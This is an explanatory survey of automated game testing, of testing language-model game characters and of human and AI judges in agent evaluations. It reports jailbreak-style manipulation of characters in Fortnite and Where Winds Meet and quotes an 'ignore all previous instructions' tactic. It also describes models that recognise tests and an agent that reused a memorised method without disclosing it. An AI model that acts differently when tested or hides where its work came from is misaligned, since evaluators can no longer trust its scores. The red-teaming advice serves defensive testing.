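Some faults appear only after a player has done something difficult, such as reaching the second stage of a boss fight. An agent that only explores may never get that far, and one that only tries to win will keep using the same successful strategy. *Wuji* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2019) describes a tester that explores and also tries to win.

Wuji's developers analysed 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games and used them to design four oracles, which are rules for deciding whether something has gone wrong. *Multi-Label Perceptual Bug Detection in Video Games using Deep Learning* (2026) lists the four kinds of bug that Wuji detects as crashes, getting stuck, logical errors and problems with game balance. A program can recognise a crash with near certainty, but whether a fight is unbalanced depends on what the designers intended, so someone has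 to set a limit or check the result.

Wuji maintains a population of agents and improves them through reinforcement learning and evolution. It scores them on winning and exploring. Exploring means reaching more of the game's possible states, which include more than places on a map. In this kind of evolution, an agent usually survives if no other agent beats it on both scores, so one that wins 90% of its fights but explores little can survive alongside one that wins 40% and explores much more.

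Zheng and colleagues tested Wuji on a simple game and two commercial ones. In the commercial games, Wuji found three bugs that the developers hadn't known about and later confirmed. Finding unknown bugs is better evidence of usefulness than finding planted ones, although three is a small number.

*A Lightweight Approach of Human-Like Playtesting* (2021) says learning-based testers like Wuji usually need large amounts of player data and computing power, as well as manual tuning. *AutoRPG* (2026) points out that Wuji connects to the game's internal code, typically on a server, so it can't show how the game performs on a player's phone. The AutoRPG system plays on the phone, using the screen image and simulated touches.

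### Finding many ways past one goalie

Learning agents tend to exploit the games they're trained on, and EA used this tendency in *NHL 26* to find ways that players could exploit the computer-controlled goalie. Fuchs and colleagues trained an agent to score against the goalie one-on-one. It earned a reward for each goal, with smaller rewards for moving the puck closer and for taking promising shots. The agent used the same controller sticks and buttons as a human player. It could act only once every five frames, and the software smoothed its stick movements, so that it wouldn't discover shots too fast for any person to make.

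With ordinary training, the agent kept finding the same two weaknesses. In 20 separate runs, it settled on one kind of shot from the left nine times and a backhand from the right 11 times. The developers would have had to fix both before the agent was likely to find anything else.

The team's method, Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery (RAID), trains a series of agents and does not reward them for repeating what earlier agents did. A goal counts as a repeat if the agent uses the same type of shot as an earlier agent, from within two metres of that agent's position. Ten rounds took 14 hours on one PC and produced ten different strategies. A run of 30 rounds took two days. In that run, 19 agents found a strategy that scored at least 10% of the time, but only three of them came in the last 11 rounds.

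The developers then reviewed the strategies and recognised six of them as exploits that playtesters had already found. The experiment used an old version of the game, from before those exploits were fixed. RAID could therefore save testers hours of repeated work after each change to the goalie, but this result doesn't show that it finds exploits people miss. Fuchs and colleagues don't say how many of the playtesters' exploits it failed to find.

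RAID can't tell an exploit from a good shot that the designers wanted to reward, so a person has to sort them. One agent surprised the researchers by learning to score without shooting. Their software recorded strategies only when the agent took a shot, so at first it missed these goals.

Confirming that a fix has worked is also hard. Two runs of RAID on the same goalie found somewhat different strategies, so a new run may miss a remaining exploit by chance. Replaying the old agent doesn't help either, because even a slight change in how the goalie moves can make the agent fail, whether or not the weakness is still there. Testers have to copy the strategy by hand and see if it still works.

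### Playing like a person or hunting for faults

An agent that imitates players will find the problems that many players run into. It will back away from a dangerous fight and bump into a companion in the doorway, which an agent rewarded for visiting new places has no particular reason to do. If the imitation is good, the agent's playthroughs also give a rough idea of how often each problem will occur.

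The same agent would probably never find the crate, because the players it imitates rarely go there. Wang and colleagues similarly criticize human testers for tending to follow common "happy paths" and miss unusual cases. An agent searching for faults may spend hours jumping at a wall until it gets through, but this is almost no evidence of how many players will do the same.

The rule of three therefore applies only to agents that play like people. If no guard falls through the floor in 30,000 realistic sessions, the studio has good reason to think that this will be rare. Finding no such fault in 30,000 attempts by a fault-hunting agent shows only that this agent, with this reward, didn't find a way to cause one.

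A studio can combine the approaches. *A Lightweight Approach of Human-Like Playtesting* describes a tool that learns tactics from people's demonstrations and uses them to test the game. Gordillo and colleagues suggest starting from recordings of human play and exploring the area around each route. This should find faults just off the normal path, where players are most likely to come across them.

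### Language models as testers

A language model can read a quest's instructions and detect when events in the game don't match them. Wang and colleagues built TITAN, which uses a language model to test online role-playing games. TITAN turns the game's data into a short description, such as "low health", and suggests about five sensible actions. If it stops making progress, it reviews screenshots and its earlier moves.

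TITAN completed 95% of 20 tasks from two commercial games and found 15 bugs. The best of the existing automated methods, which included Wuji, completed 82% and found nine. Four of the bugs TITAN found were previously unknown, and eight real testing operations have used it. But the sensible actions suggested to TITAN may steer it away from exploits. Wang and colleagues give attacking somebody in the middle of a conversation as an example of an inappropriate action, yet a player looking for exploits would try it. TITAN can ignore the suggestions and keeps track of what it hasn't explored, which should reduce this problem.

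At Riot Games, Maniar and Banatt built a game tester called Buddy from existing language models (*Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, 2026). They tried it on Dogwood, an unpublished role-playing game, so the models couldn't have read a walkthrough. Told only to "win the game", Buddy could play for more than 45 minutes and complete the main quest. With a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, a run typically cost $0.69, so 30,000 runs would cost about $21,000.

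Many of the difficulties Buddy had in ordinary runs came from broken navigation meshes, which can trap computer-controlled characters in the same places. In one run, it got stuck between a cart and a rock, freed itself after several attempts and continued the quest. But in these runs the player character was invincible and won every fight instantly, so they were of little use for judging the quality of the enemies.

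Maniar and Banatt then created BugGym, a set of 48 pairs of test scenarios. In each pair, only one version had a planted bug. The bugs included missing characters, misleading directions, and an essential item that appeared 0.5% of the time instead of 50%. Buddy had to complete the quest and report anything wrong without seeing the game's code.

A separate language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, used the code, a list of the planted bugs and a record of Buddy's actions to sort the reports. If a report didn't match a planted bug, the model checked whether it described a real bug the developers had created by accident.

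| Model playing the game | Planted bugs found (of 48) | Share of reports that were correct | Accidental bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 (43.8%) | 91.7% | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 (54.2%) | 95.9% | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 (64.6%) | 98.5% | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 (64.6%) | 89.3% | 10 |

Developers could trust most of these reports, but even the best models missed 17 of the 48 planted bugs. The differences between models are less certain. With only 48 bugs, the 95% confidence interval for the top score runs from about 50% to 77%. The two best models also had 45 minutes per scenario while the others had 30, and GPT-6.1 Sol judged its own reports. The accidental bugs are encouraging because planted bugs are limited to faults that somebody thought of. Another benchmark, *GBQA*, also uses planted bugs, 124 in 30 games.

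Instructions can change how Buddy plays. When told to win through heroic conquest, it confronted the Goblin King, and when told to avoid unnecessary conflict, it finished the game through diplomacy. A studio could vary the instructions to test routes that one style of play would miss. Maniar and Banatt don't claim that these styles faithfully imitate real players.

Another model can turn a successful run into a script that repeats it without any language model. One such script completed the whole game in 7.6 minutes. This makes it easy to check every new version of the game, but the script follows a known solution, so developers would learn little from even a thousand successful replays about what happens to a player who does something else. Buddy also skips some of what players have to do. When it gives a command to talk to a character, the software walks there and opens the conversation.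 Buddy could therefore miss a button that doesn't work.

### Models that watch recordings

Vision-language models, which interpret images and text, can look for faults that never appear in the game's data, such as a missing texture. *VideoGameQA-Bench* (2025) tests these models on 2,236 image and 1,200 video samples, most of which come from more than 800 real games.

*How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?* (Lu, Senchenko and colleagues, 2026) tried this on footage from a studio's own automated tests. Studios often run a game overnight to see whether it crashes, and nobody watches most of the video. The researchers took 100 videos, totalling 41 hours, and picked out 19,738 frames in which the picture had changed noticeably. They asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, whether each frame showed a bug, and one researcher labelled all the frames by hand for comparison.

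The model flagged 2,002 of the 4.3 million frames in the videos, so people would have far fewer to check. About half of the flagged frames showed a bug. In a sample of 1,000 results, nearly half concerned error messages that the test software printed on the screen, which a simpler text-reading program could have found.

Its overall accuracy was 72%. The published figures are averages over videos, but if they roughly hold for all the frames together, the model caught about 1,000 faulty frames and missed about 4,500, and a program that called every frame normal would have been about as accurate. The model may have missed far fewer bugs than frames, because one bug often appears in many frames. Adding a second model to check the answers and supplying similar old bug reports raised precision to 57% and accuracy to 75% at best, at about twice the cost.

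A newer model might do much better, but it would still miss many faults in characters if it judged one frame at a time. For example, a guard who has been walking into a wall for ten minutes looks normal in a single frame.

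## Testing characters driven by language models

If a guard in a game runs on a language model and players can say anything to him, testers have no list of lines to read. If he has 200 recorded lines instead, one editor can read them all in an afternoon. In most games the player also picks from a few set replies, so the writers know which line can follow which. A conversation with four choices at each of five steps has 1,024 possible paths, and a program can check every one.

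Studios have been announcing characters driven by language models since at least February 2023, when NetEase said that characters in its mobile game *Ni Shui Han* would generate dialogue freely (TechNode, 2023). Carnegie Mellon University describes a game in which players question three ChatGPT-powered characters to find out which is a witch. One of the game's designers said that no two playthroughs had been the same. Replies vary because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and because a character's instructions often include what has happened so far. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) points out that turning off the randomness helps only a little, because small changes in the situation can still change the reply. A tester who talks to a guard on a quiet evening therefore learns little about how he will talk after a gunfight.

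The company that runs the model can also change the guard's behavior by updating or withdrawing the model, even if the studio has altered nothing. The studio then has to repeat its tests.

### Interviews in Smallville

In *Generative Agents* (2023), the best-known study of whether such characters are believable, Park, O'Brien and colleagues built a small town called Smallville, where a language model ran 25 characters. Each character kept a written record of what it observed, drew broader conclusions from the record two or three times a day, and planned its day in advance. The plans were necessary because a model that considers only the present moment would send Klaus, a student, to lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00, although each decision would look sensible on its own.

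After two days of game time, the researchers asked each character 25 questions about itself, its memories, its plans, its conclusions about other people, and its reactions to events such as a burning breakfast. The full system and three versions with access to less of the record answered the questions. For a human comparison, a different crowdworker for each character watched a replay of that character's life and answered in its voice. Then 100 evaluators each watched one character's replay and ranked the five versions' answers by believability.

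The researchers turned the rankings into TrueSkill scores. The last column below converts the scores into expected preferences, assuming TrueSkill's standard settings.

| Source of the answers | Score | How often the full system would beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 | – |
| No conclusions | 26.88 | 69% |
| No conclusions or plans | 25.64 | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 88% |
| No record at all | 21.21 | 93% |

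Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no record. Park and colleagues also describe the gap between the top and bottom scores as eight standard deviations. A standard deviation in TrueSkill measures uncertainty about a score and shrinks as more people vote, so this figure doesn't show how much more believable the top-scoring answers were.

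The crowdworkers weren't professional writers, so the result also doesn't show that generated characters beat professionally written ones. The researchers checked only that one of each worker's answers was coherent and in character. Four of the 25 sets failed that check, and other workers redid them. The researchers intended the comparison as a test of basic competence. A studio would compare the system with dialogue that its own writers had revised several times.

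The full system made mistakes too. Tom remembered that he planned to discuss the local election at a Valentine's Day party, but wasn't sure there was a party. Isabella correctly said that a neighbour was running for mayor, but made up a claim that he would make an announcement the next day. Yuriko said her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, apparently because the model confused him with the 18th-century economist.

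The interviews tested what characters said about their lives more than how they behaved. For example, twelve characters heard about Isabella's party and five came. When the researchers interviewed the other seven, three gave reasons for staying away, but four said they were interested and had never made plans to go. These four characters' answers would probably have seemed believable to someone who didn't know they had missed the party.

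The researchers found other odd behaviour by studying the whole two days. Characters walked into an occupied one-person bathroom, entered shops after closing time and started going to the bar for lunch. They were also too agreeable. Isabella rarely rejected other characters' ideas for her party, including a Shakespeare reading, and eventually said she was very interested in literature herself. No evaluators rated any of this behaviour, so the study doesn't show how much it would bother a player.

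### What later studies measured

Mian and colleagues reviewed 42 papers, published between 2023 and 2026, on language-model characters and related agents. Sixteen didn't compare their system with any baseline. Nineteen compared it with versions of itself with parts removed, as the Smallville study did. Only seven used scripted dialogue or a static character as a baseline, which is the comparison a studio most needs when deciding whether to replace its scripts.

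Some of these gaps are less serious than they look. Just over half of the papers were about simulations or more general agents, such as programs that gather materials in *Minecraft*, and it would make little sense to compare those with a scripted shopkeeper. The review also left out studios' technical reports, so studios may be testing more thoroughly than the published research suggests.

The typical user study had about 25 to 30 participants, often students at one university. If 65% of all players preferred one of two characters, a study that asked 30 people to choose between them would find a statistically significant preference only about 36% of the time. Combining small studies could help, but these used incompatible measures, including several questionnaires about players' experience, a usability scale, task success rates and word overlap with a reference answer. In 33 of the 42 papers,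 the researchers described the validity of their evaluation as an open problem.

Word overlap is a particularly poor guide to dialogue. *Emotion-Aware and Context-Grounded Dialogue Agents for Personalized Video Game Interactions* (Adjeisah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a talking companion and a test set of 512 situations from commercial games, each with a reference reply that a person had edited until it was natural, relevant, coherent and expressive. In one sample, a player under heavy attack says "We need support", and the companion replies that heavy support is on its way. "Hold on, I'm coming" would be just as good, but would share almost no words with that reply. The reference replies also began as the output of a Llama 2 model, and the companion used Llama 2, so the comparison may favour its style. A test that looks only at the text also can't detect whether the companion's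 promise of support is true. The companion was designed to talk without affecting the game, so the promise is false unless the game happens to send help.

Very few of the systems had much protection against bad replies. In 37 papers, the researchers relied at least partly on instructions telling the model what role to play, which players can often persuade the model to ignore. Only two of the 42 systems had runtime guardrails, which are separate checks on the model's input or output during play.

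### Waiting for an answer

Only seven of the papers reported how long their systems took to respond. According to Mian and colleagues, characters that used large models over the internet took roughly 2.6 to 15 seconds, while game designers commonly aim for less than one second. In the study with the 15-second delay, 40% of participants complained about it.

People normally answer a question, or at least look up, within about a second. A guard who stands motionless for seven seconds before replying looks broken. Playtesters of *Halo* similarly mistook a deliberate pause by enemies for a bug. In a fight, the reply may also be out of date by the time it arrives, such as a warning about a sniper who has already moved.

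These figures come mostly from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Switching from GPT-4 to GPT-4o cut one system's delay from 5.6 to 2.6 seconds in the same game, and newer models may be faster still. Fourteen papers used smaller models to save time or computing power, but none measured how this affected the dialogue's quality. One team ran a small model on the player's computer and found that it couldn't give the characters distinct enough personalities.

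Another team had a language model write several versions of each line before release. During play, simple software chose between them in less than a second. This approach rules out open conversation, but an editor is once again able to read every line.

### Darth Vader's first morning

Epic Games added an AI-voiced Darth Vader to its online shooter *Fortnite* on 16 May 2025. Players could recruit him to their squad and talk to him through a microphone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies, and other software recreated the voice of the actor James Earl Jones. Epic told Game File that it had written instructions and built filters to prevent harmful replies (*AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*).

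Fortnite's AI-driven Darth Vader was swearing within hours of his release. One streamer put a swear word in a question about food, and he repeated it while scolding her for vulgarity. According to a leaker quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025), his instructions prohibited him from saying or repeating offensive words. The reply suited his character well, so a tester checking only whether he sounded like Vader might have approved it.

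Epic said that within 30 minutes of the swearing it sent out a hotfix, a small correction released without waiting for the next full update. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* puts the announcement at 11:19 a.m. Eastern time. Epic made another fix after a clip in which Vader appeared to use an anti-gay slur. It said Vader was replying to a player's words about carcinogens. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) describes several other offensive clips. In its public replies, Epic promised that Vader wouldn't respond in these ways again but didn't explain what had changed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had blocked a few words or a whole type of reply.

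Epic also told Game File that Vader leaves the squad if a player keeps trying to make him break his rules, and that the player can't recruit him again in that session. Children need a parent's consent to talk to him. Making him leave limits what one persistent player can do, but it does much less against many players who each try once or twice. Half an hour is a fast response, but people had already recorded and shared the clips.

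### Talking a character into a reward

*Where Winds Meet*, a martial arts game by Everstone Studio, had about 190,000 people playing at once on Steam around its global launch in November 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs*. Some of its characters chat freely and set the player tasks, such as finding buried treasure. A satisfied character becomes friendlier and occasionally sends gifts.

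Players soon discovered that they could skip the tasks. PCGamesN reported that some repeated the character's words back as questions until it thanked them and ended the conversation. Others described themselves doing what the character had asked, in the style that characters use for their own actions, and it responded as if they had done it. Players also drew characters into sexual role-play, as a screenshot in Kotaku's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Finding Clever And Sexy Ways* (2025) shows. Neither article reports a fix or other response from Everstone.

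The characters' readiness to believe players resembles the agreeableness of the characters in Smallville, though the two games use different systems. The more basic fault seems to be that the game used the conversation to determine whether the player had finished the task. If it checked its own records instead, a player could still convince a character that the treasure had been found, but wouldn't get a gift for it.

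Early reviewers may have had little chance to find any of this. Wccftech's *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game's Best Feature* says that the characters only repeated set lines to its writer during the review period. The open conversations worked once the game was live.

As that headline suggests, some players enjoyed getting the characters to step out of their roles. PCGamesN's *Wuxia action RPG Where Winds Meet rockets up the Steam charts* quotes one who developed an advertising strategy for a woodcutter and found the conversations the most enjoyable part of the game. Blocking everything out of character would prevent this fun as well as the abuse. Studios would do better to decide in advance which lapses are harmful, which give players unearned rewards and which are just funny.

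*NetEase's Where Winds Meet tops 100M players worldwide* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that the game had more than 100 million players by August 2026. If each player had one conversation, a fault that occurs once in a million conversations would appear about 100 times. By the rule of three, testers would need about three million conversations without the fault to show that it was that rare.

More such characters arrived in 2026. Koei Tecmo turned the heroine of its *Atelier Ryza* games into a chatbot (Haddick, 2026, *Popular RPG Series Turns Female Protagonist Into AI Companion*). Fans of those games already know how she talks, so they are likely to notice mistakes in her speech that they would miss in a new character's. Krafton's talking teammate for *PUBG* also has to do what it says it will do. Many players were sceptical when its public test was announced (Allan, 2026, *'I look forward to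 the comedy that this feature will produce'*), but this shows only what they expected. Krafton's Hyunseung Kim was due to speak in November about lessons from testing it with players and from its live release (AI and Games Conference, 2026, *From NPCs to Teammates*).

### A test plan for a talking guard

Suppose the guard outside the warehouse can now talk. He should let in anyone with a pass and nobody else, and he is supposed to be bored, cold and loyal to his employer.

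The developers can remove some risks before testing. They can make the gate open only for a player who has the pass, so players can't get through by making up a story. They can also leave the code for the safe out of the guard's instructions, since he doesn't need it, so players can't get it from him. They record the exact model, instructions and settings, because test results apply only to that combination.

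They then write about 50 fixed scenarios. Each one specifies the time, what the guard remembers and what the player wants. In some, the player asks the way to the harbour. In others, the player claims to be the guard's brother, or an alarm goes off mid-sentence. Scripting all the player's lines won't work for long, because the guard may ask a question that the next line doesn't answer. Scripting only the opening line works better, with a person or a second language model continuing the conversation with a set aim.

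A program can check whether the gate stayed shut, how long each reply took and whether the guard did what he said he would. People have to judge his tone at first, but another language model can do most of this once the team has checked that its judgments match people's.

One run of each scenario isn't enough to catch an occasional bad answer. Software can run each one 60 times overnight, for a total of 3,000 runs. If they all go well, the rule of three puts the overall failure rate in these scenarios below about 0.1%, but any one scenario could still fail up to about 5% of the time. Players will also create situations that these scenarios don't cover.

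Mian and colleagues say that characters often contradict themselves within a session and forget the story between sessions, so long sessions need separate tests. Suppose one in 200 of a guard's replies contradicts something he said earlier. A ten-reply conversation then has a 5% chance of containing a contradiction, but 400 replies over a whole game have an 87% chance. The real chance over a whole game may be higher, because a longer history gives him more to contradict. A tester can tell the guard her name, return hours later and ask for it. She can also ask about a fight that never happened, to see whether he claims to remember it. The team then compares the failure rates for early and late replies.

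The studio should also pay people to break him, with definite goals such as making him say something offensive, give away the plot or hand over a reward. They should try to mislead him through their own characters' names and any other text in the game that he can read. In a multiplayer game, they should check whether one player can change how he treats everyone else. The team turns each successful attack into a new scenario with several variations, since players will soon get around a fix that blocks only the original wording. It then reruns the ordinary scenarios, because a fix may make the guard so suspicious that he refuses to give directions to the harbour. Before launch, the team needs a quick way to change the filters or switch the guard back to set lines, and should rehearse using it.

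Finally, the studio needs to know whether players like the talking guard more than one with a good script. Players can try both guards in random order and pick the one they prefer. If the true preference is 60% to 40%, the studio needs about 200 players for an 80% chance of detecting it, roughly seven times as many as in a typical published study. The scripted guard will answer faster, which could decide the result, so a second group can compare the two with the scripted guard's replies delayed to match. If the talking guard does much better in the second comparison, his delay is a large part of the problem. The studio should also ask players again after a few weeks, when the novelty of a guard who can discuss anything may have worn off.

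## Which lessons about human judges carry over to open-ended AI agents

The language model behind a talking guard in a game can also write software, answer customers or steer a robot. Evaluators of such agents often need human judges too. Most of what game developers learned about judges still holds when people judge whether a machine seems human, but less of it holds when they judge whether the machine has done its job.

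### Comparing machines with people under the same conditions

The human players in the 2012 BotPrize averaged only 41%, so a bot's score meant little unless it was compared with theirs. Turing tests of language models need the same comparison. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), judges chatted for five minutes with either a person or a machine and then said which it was. They called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, which is above a 50% pass mark but below the 67% for real people. A judge who met equal numbers of each would have been right about 57% of the time, which is poor but better than guessing. In an earlier test, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the best version of GPT-4 scored 49.7% and people scored 66%.

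A very large sample doesn't remove this problem. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. Players were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when their partner was a bot. They were better at telling bots from people than the 60% figure alone suggests. For the overall figure to reach 68%, they must have called people human in more than 68% of games, compared with 40% for bots.

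In every game in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), a judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen. After five minutes, the judge chose which one they thought was human. The experiment had 1,023 games and 284 participants, some of them students and the others paid participants from the recruitment website Prolific. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human.

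| Machine | Students | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without one | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% |

The persona was an instruction to write like a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, to check that the judges could detect a weak imitation, since judges who choose at random would make any machine look human. This check takes little effort, and a contest for game bots could use it too.

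When GPT-4.5 used the persona, judges chose it as the human in 73% of its 254 games. MirrorBot got the same "more human than human" result, but this sample is large enough to rule out luck. LLaMa came closer to being indistinguishable, at 56% overall, but its rates with the two groups of judges differed by 19 points. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in 400 times. The instructions to the models also differed slightly between the groups, so the judges may not fully explain the gap. Still, as with game characters, an agent that passes with one audience may not pass with another.

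Small tests of language models are as inconclusive as small tests of bots. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the researchers expected judges in Finland to detect a language model more often than chance because of the language and culture. The judges' final verdicts were 17 correct, 16 incorrect and three undecided, and the model met the criterion for passing the researchers had set in advance. Without the undecided verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about 35% to 69%, so judges who could really spot the machine two times in three might easily have produced this result.

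### Robots that a person might be driving

Similar tests now exist for robots. Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025), in *AI or Human?*, had 34 people ask a robot for information and decide whether to hand it a package. A remote person controlled the robot for half of the participants, and a language model controlled it for the other half. Each participant had four interactions and judged after each one whether a person or an AI was in control. Of the 136 judgments, 71 (52%) were right.

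Judges called the model human in 22% of its interactions and the human operators human in 26% of theirs. They guessed AI most of the time in both cases, so the model's low score alone doesn't show that it failed. Participants heard the model's and the human operators' words in the same synthetic voice, and the same software moved the robot. These controls make the comparison fair, but they also remove much of what might have distinguished a person from a machine. The result is therefore about the choice of words and actions, and is little evidence of whether a robot can move or speak like a person. It also depends on only two human operators and on people who judged the same operator four times.

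*React to This (RTT)* (Zhang, Etesam and Lim, 2025) proposes a test without words. A person interacts with a robot or animated character for one minute and then says whether someone was operating it remotely. An autonomous character passes if most people believe that someone was. In the first trial, 20 people met six characters on a screen, all controlled by a human operator. Only eight participants suspected that any of the characters had an operator. The most suspected character, which looked human, was suspected by only four people, so all six human-operated characters would have failed the test.

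The researchers had told participants that the characters were autonomous, which must have lowered these numbers. They recommend including both autonomous and human-controlled characters in future. Even so, the trial is a good reason to test the human operators before setting a pass mark. Some participants thought a quick response showed that a person was in control, while one thought it made a machine more likely.

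The need for a human baseline carries over to agents that do ordinary work, but the baseline becomes a person attempting the same task with the same instructions, tools and time. For an agent that writes messages in its owner's name, it would be another person imitating the owner. Wellyanto and colleagues used this comparison to test a system that imitated one of them. Judges who knew that researcher chose the system over a friend doing the same imitation in seven of ten rounds, and chose the real person over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from guessing, but the design tests whether the system can pass for a particular person, which is more useful to know than whether it seems human.

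### Judges who know the work

Regular players of shooting games were better at recognising bots than people who preferred other games. For chatbots, the evidence on experience is mixed. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 test, judges who knew more about language models or had played more rounds were more accurate, but their 2025 experiment found no consistent effect of knowledge or chatbot use. Judges' tactics seemed to matter more than their experience. Those who said something strange, or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, were the most accurate, but in 61% of rounds judges made small talk. The BotPrize judge who escaped from bots with a trick also learned more by provoking them than he could have by watching.

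Gonçalves (2025) explains in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that Turing wanted ordinary judges because he expected experts to dismiss a machine's intelligence once they could explain its behaviour, and because he wanted the test to reflect a change in public opinion. But someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a company's billing software needs a judge who would notice if it calculated refunds incorrectly.

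The MineRL BASALT contests, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021 and 2022, fall between games and work. They took place in *Minecraft*, a game about building and exploring in a world made of blocks, but the agents were given four jobs, which were to find a cave, make a waterfall, build a pen for village animals and build a house in the style of the village. Although a program can check a fence for gaps, nobody has a formula for whether a house suits its neighbours, so the organisers gave no score during play. Entrants instead trained their agents largely on recordings of people playing.

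Judges watched pairs of videos and said which player had done the task better, and TrueSkill turned their choices into a ranking. In 2022, human players ranked above all the agents. The contests show that paired comparison works well for tasks with no automatic score, as long as a judge can see the whole result in a few minutes. A judge would learn very little from a clip of an agent that spent a day rewriting billing software, because the important fault might be in one line that never appears on screen.

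A ranking also can't show whether even the best agent is good enough. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, instead grades agents against what it expects of its own employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October 2026 round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would have. It got one attempt and no human help.

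The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The requirements they missed may have been the hard ones, so they could not necessarily do 65% of the job. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a human had submitted it.

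Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when people graded the models' work by hand in the next round, Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor would at analysing a data centre.

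The gap is a good reason for employers to try agents on their own work before choosing one. But the estimate of its size is rough, because with only 11 tasks, one complete failure in place of a complete success would move the average by nine points. The choice of tasks also affects the scores. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. This keeps the test difficult but makes the average a poor guide to how much of Epoch's work AI can now do.

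An employer's standard needs a human baseline as well, because managers often send back employees' first drafts. If new employees working without feedback met 80% of the requirements, an agent that met 82% would be about as useful as a new employee, though neither would be ready to work unsupervised. Graders should also not know whether a person or an AI did the work, because someone who expects an AI to make a certain mistake may look harder for it.

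### Language models as judges

Grading by hand is slow, so evaluators often ask a language model to do it. In the experiments on imitating particular people's writing, an automatic judge was usually at least as good as people at finding the real reply. But *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that people were better than AI models at telling humans from machines in spoken conversations. People were right about 73% of the time, while nine models averaged 45% and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several models labelled most of the conversations as human, so they would have judged almost any machine to be human. Newer models may well do better, but an evaluator would still have to check them on the kind of material they would be grading.

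For text, evaluators can run this check on existing conversations. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gives automatic judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment, for which human verdicts already exist. Evaluators can see whether an automatic judge identifies the real person more often than people did, and whether it makes the same mistakes.

Models also tend to prefer their own output. In Hong's work study, they preferred it even to better work by humans. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

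Collecting more judgements doesn't remove a judge's bias. Suppose two agents are equally good, but the judge is built on the same model as one of them and chooses that agent 60% of the time. After 20 comparisons, the result might be 12 to 8, which could easily be chance. After 1,000, it would be about 600 to 400, and the evaluator would be almost certain, wrongly, that the favoured agent was better.

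Using judges from several developers should reduce the bias towards a judge's own model, although the judges may share some preferences. Removing the agents' names is sensible but may not be enough, since a model could still favour its own style. To measure the remaining bias, the evaluator can ask experts to select pairs of equally good answers, with one answer in each pair from the judge's own model, and count how often the judge chooses that answer. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) uses a related design for the Turing test, in which both people and GPT-5 judge answers written by people and by GPT-5. If the model favours machine-written answers but people don't, answer quality is unlikely to be the reason.

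Game developers have seldom had to worry about this bias because most of their judges were people, but their reasons for checking an automatic judge against human ones also apply here.

### When the tested system notices the test

In games, having to judge bots changes how human players behave. In the experiment with reporting forms, the ranking of two bots even reversed when players no longer had to judge them. The bots followed the same programs either way, whereas a language model can respond to signs that someone is testing it.

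Jones and Bergen's experiment shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on what it is told about its situation. Adding a persona description to the prompt raised the same GPT-4.5 model's score from 36% to 73%. All of their prompts told the models that they were in a Turing test, but in other evaluations, developers want to see how an agent behaves when it thinks the work is real. An agent that detects the test may behave better, or just differently.

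There is good evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported that leading models sometimes write, in their reasoning before acting, that a task looks like a test. In some experiments, models also distinguished test conversations from real ones much more accurately than chance. The problem persists in current models. Such a remark doesn't prove that the model then acted differently, and a model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

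Agents can recognise the source of a task too. In Owen and Bye (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, agents had to invent a method for training AI that would match one from a recent paper. GPT-6 Astra had apparently seen the paper during training. It searched the code for the method's abbreviation, then rebuilt part of the method without mentioning where it came from. Its score therefore partly reflected its memory of the paper, not just the ability to invent that the evaluators wanted to measure.

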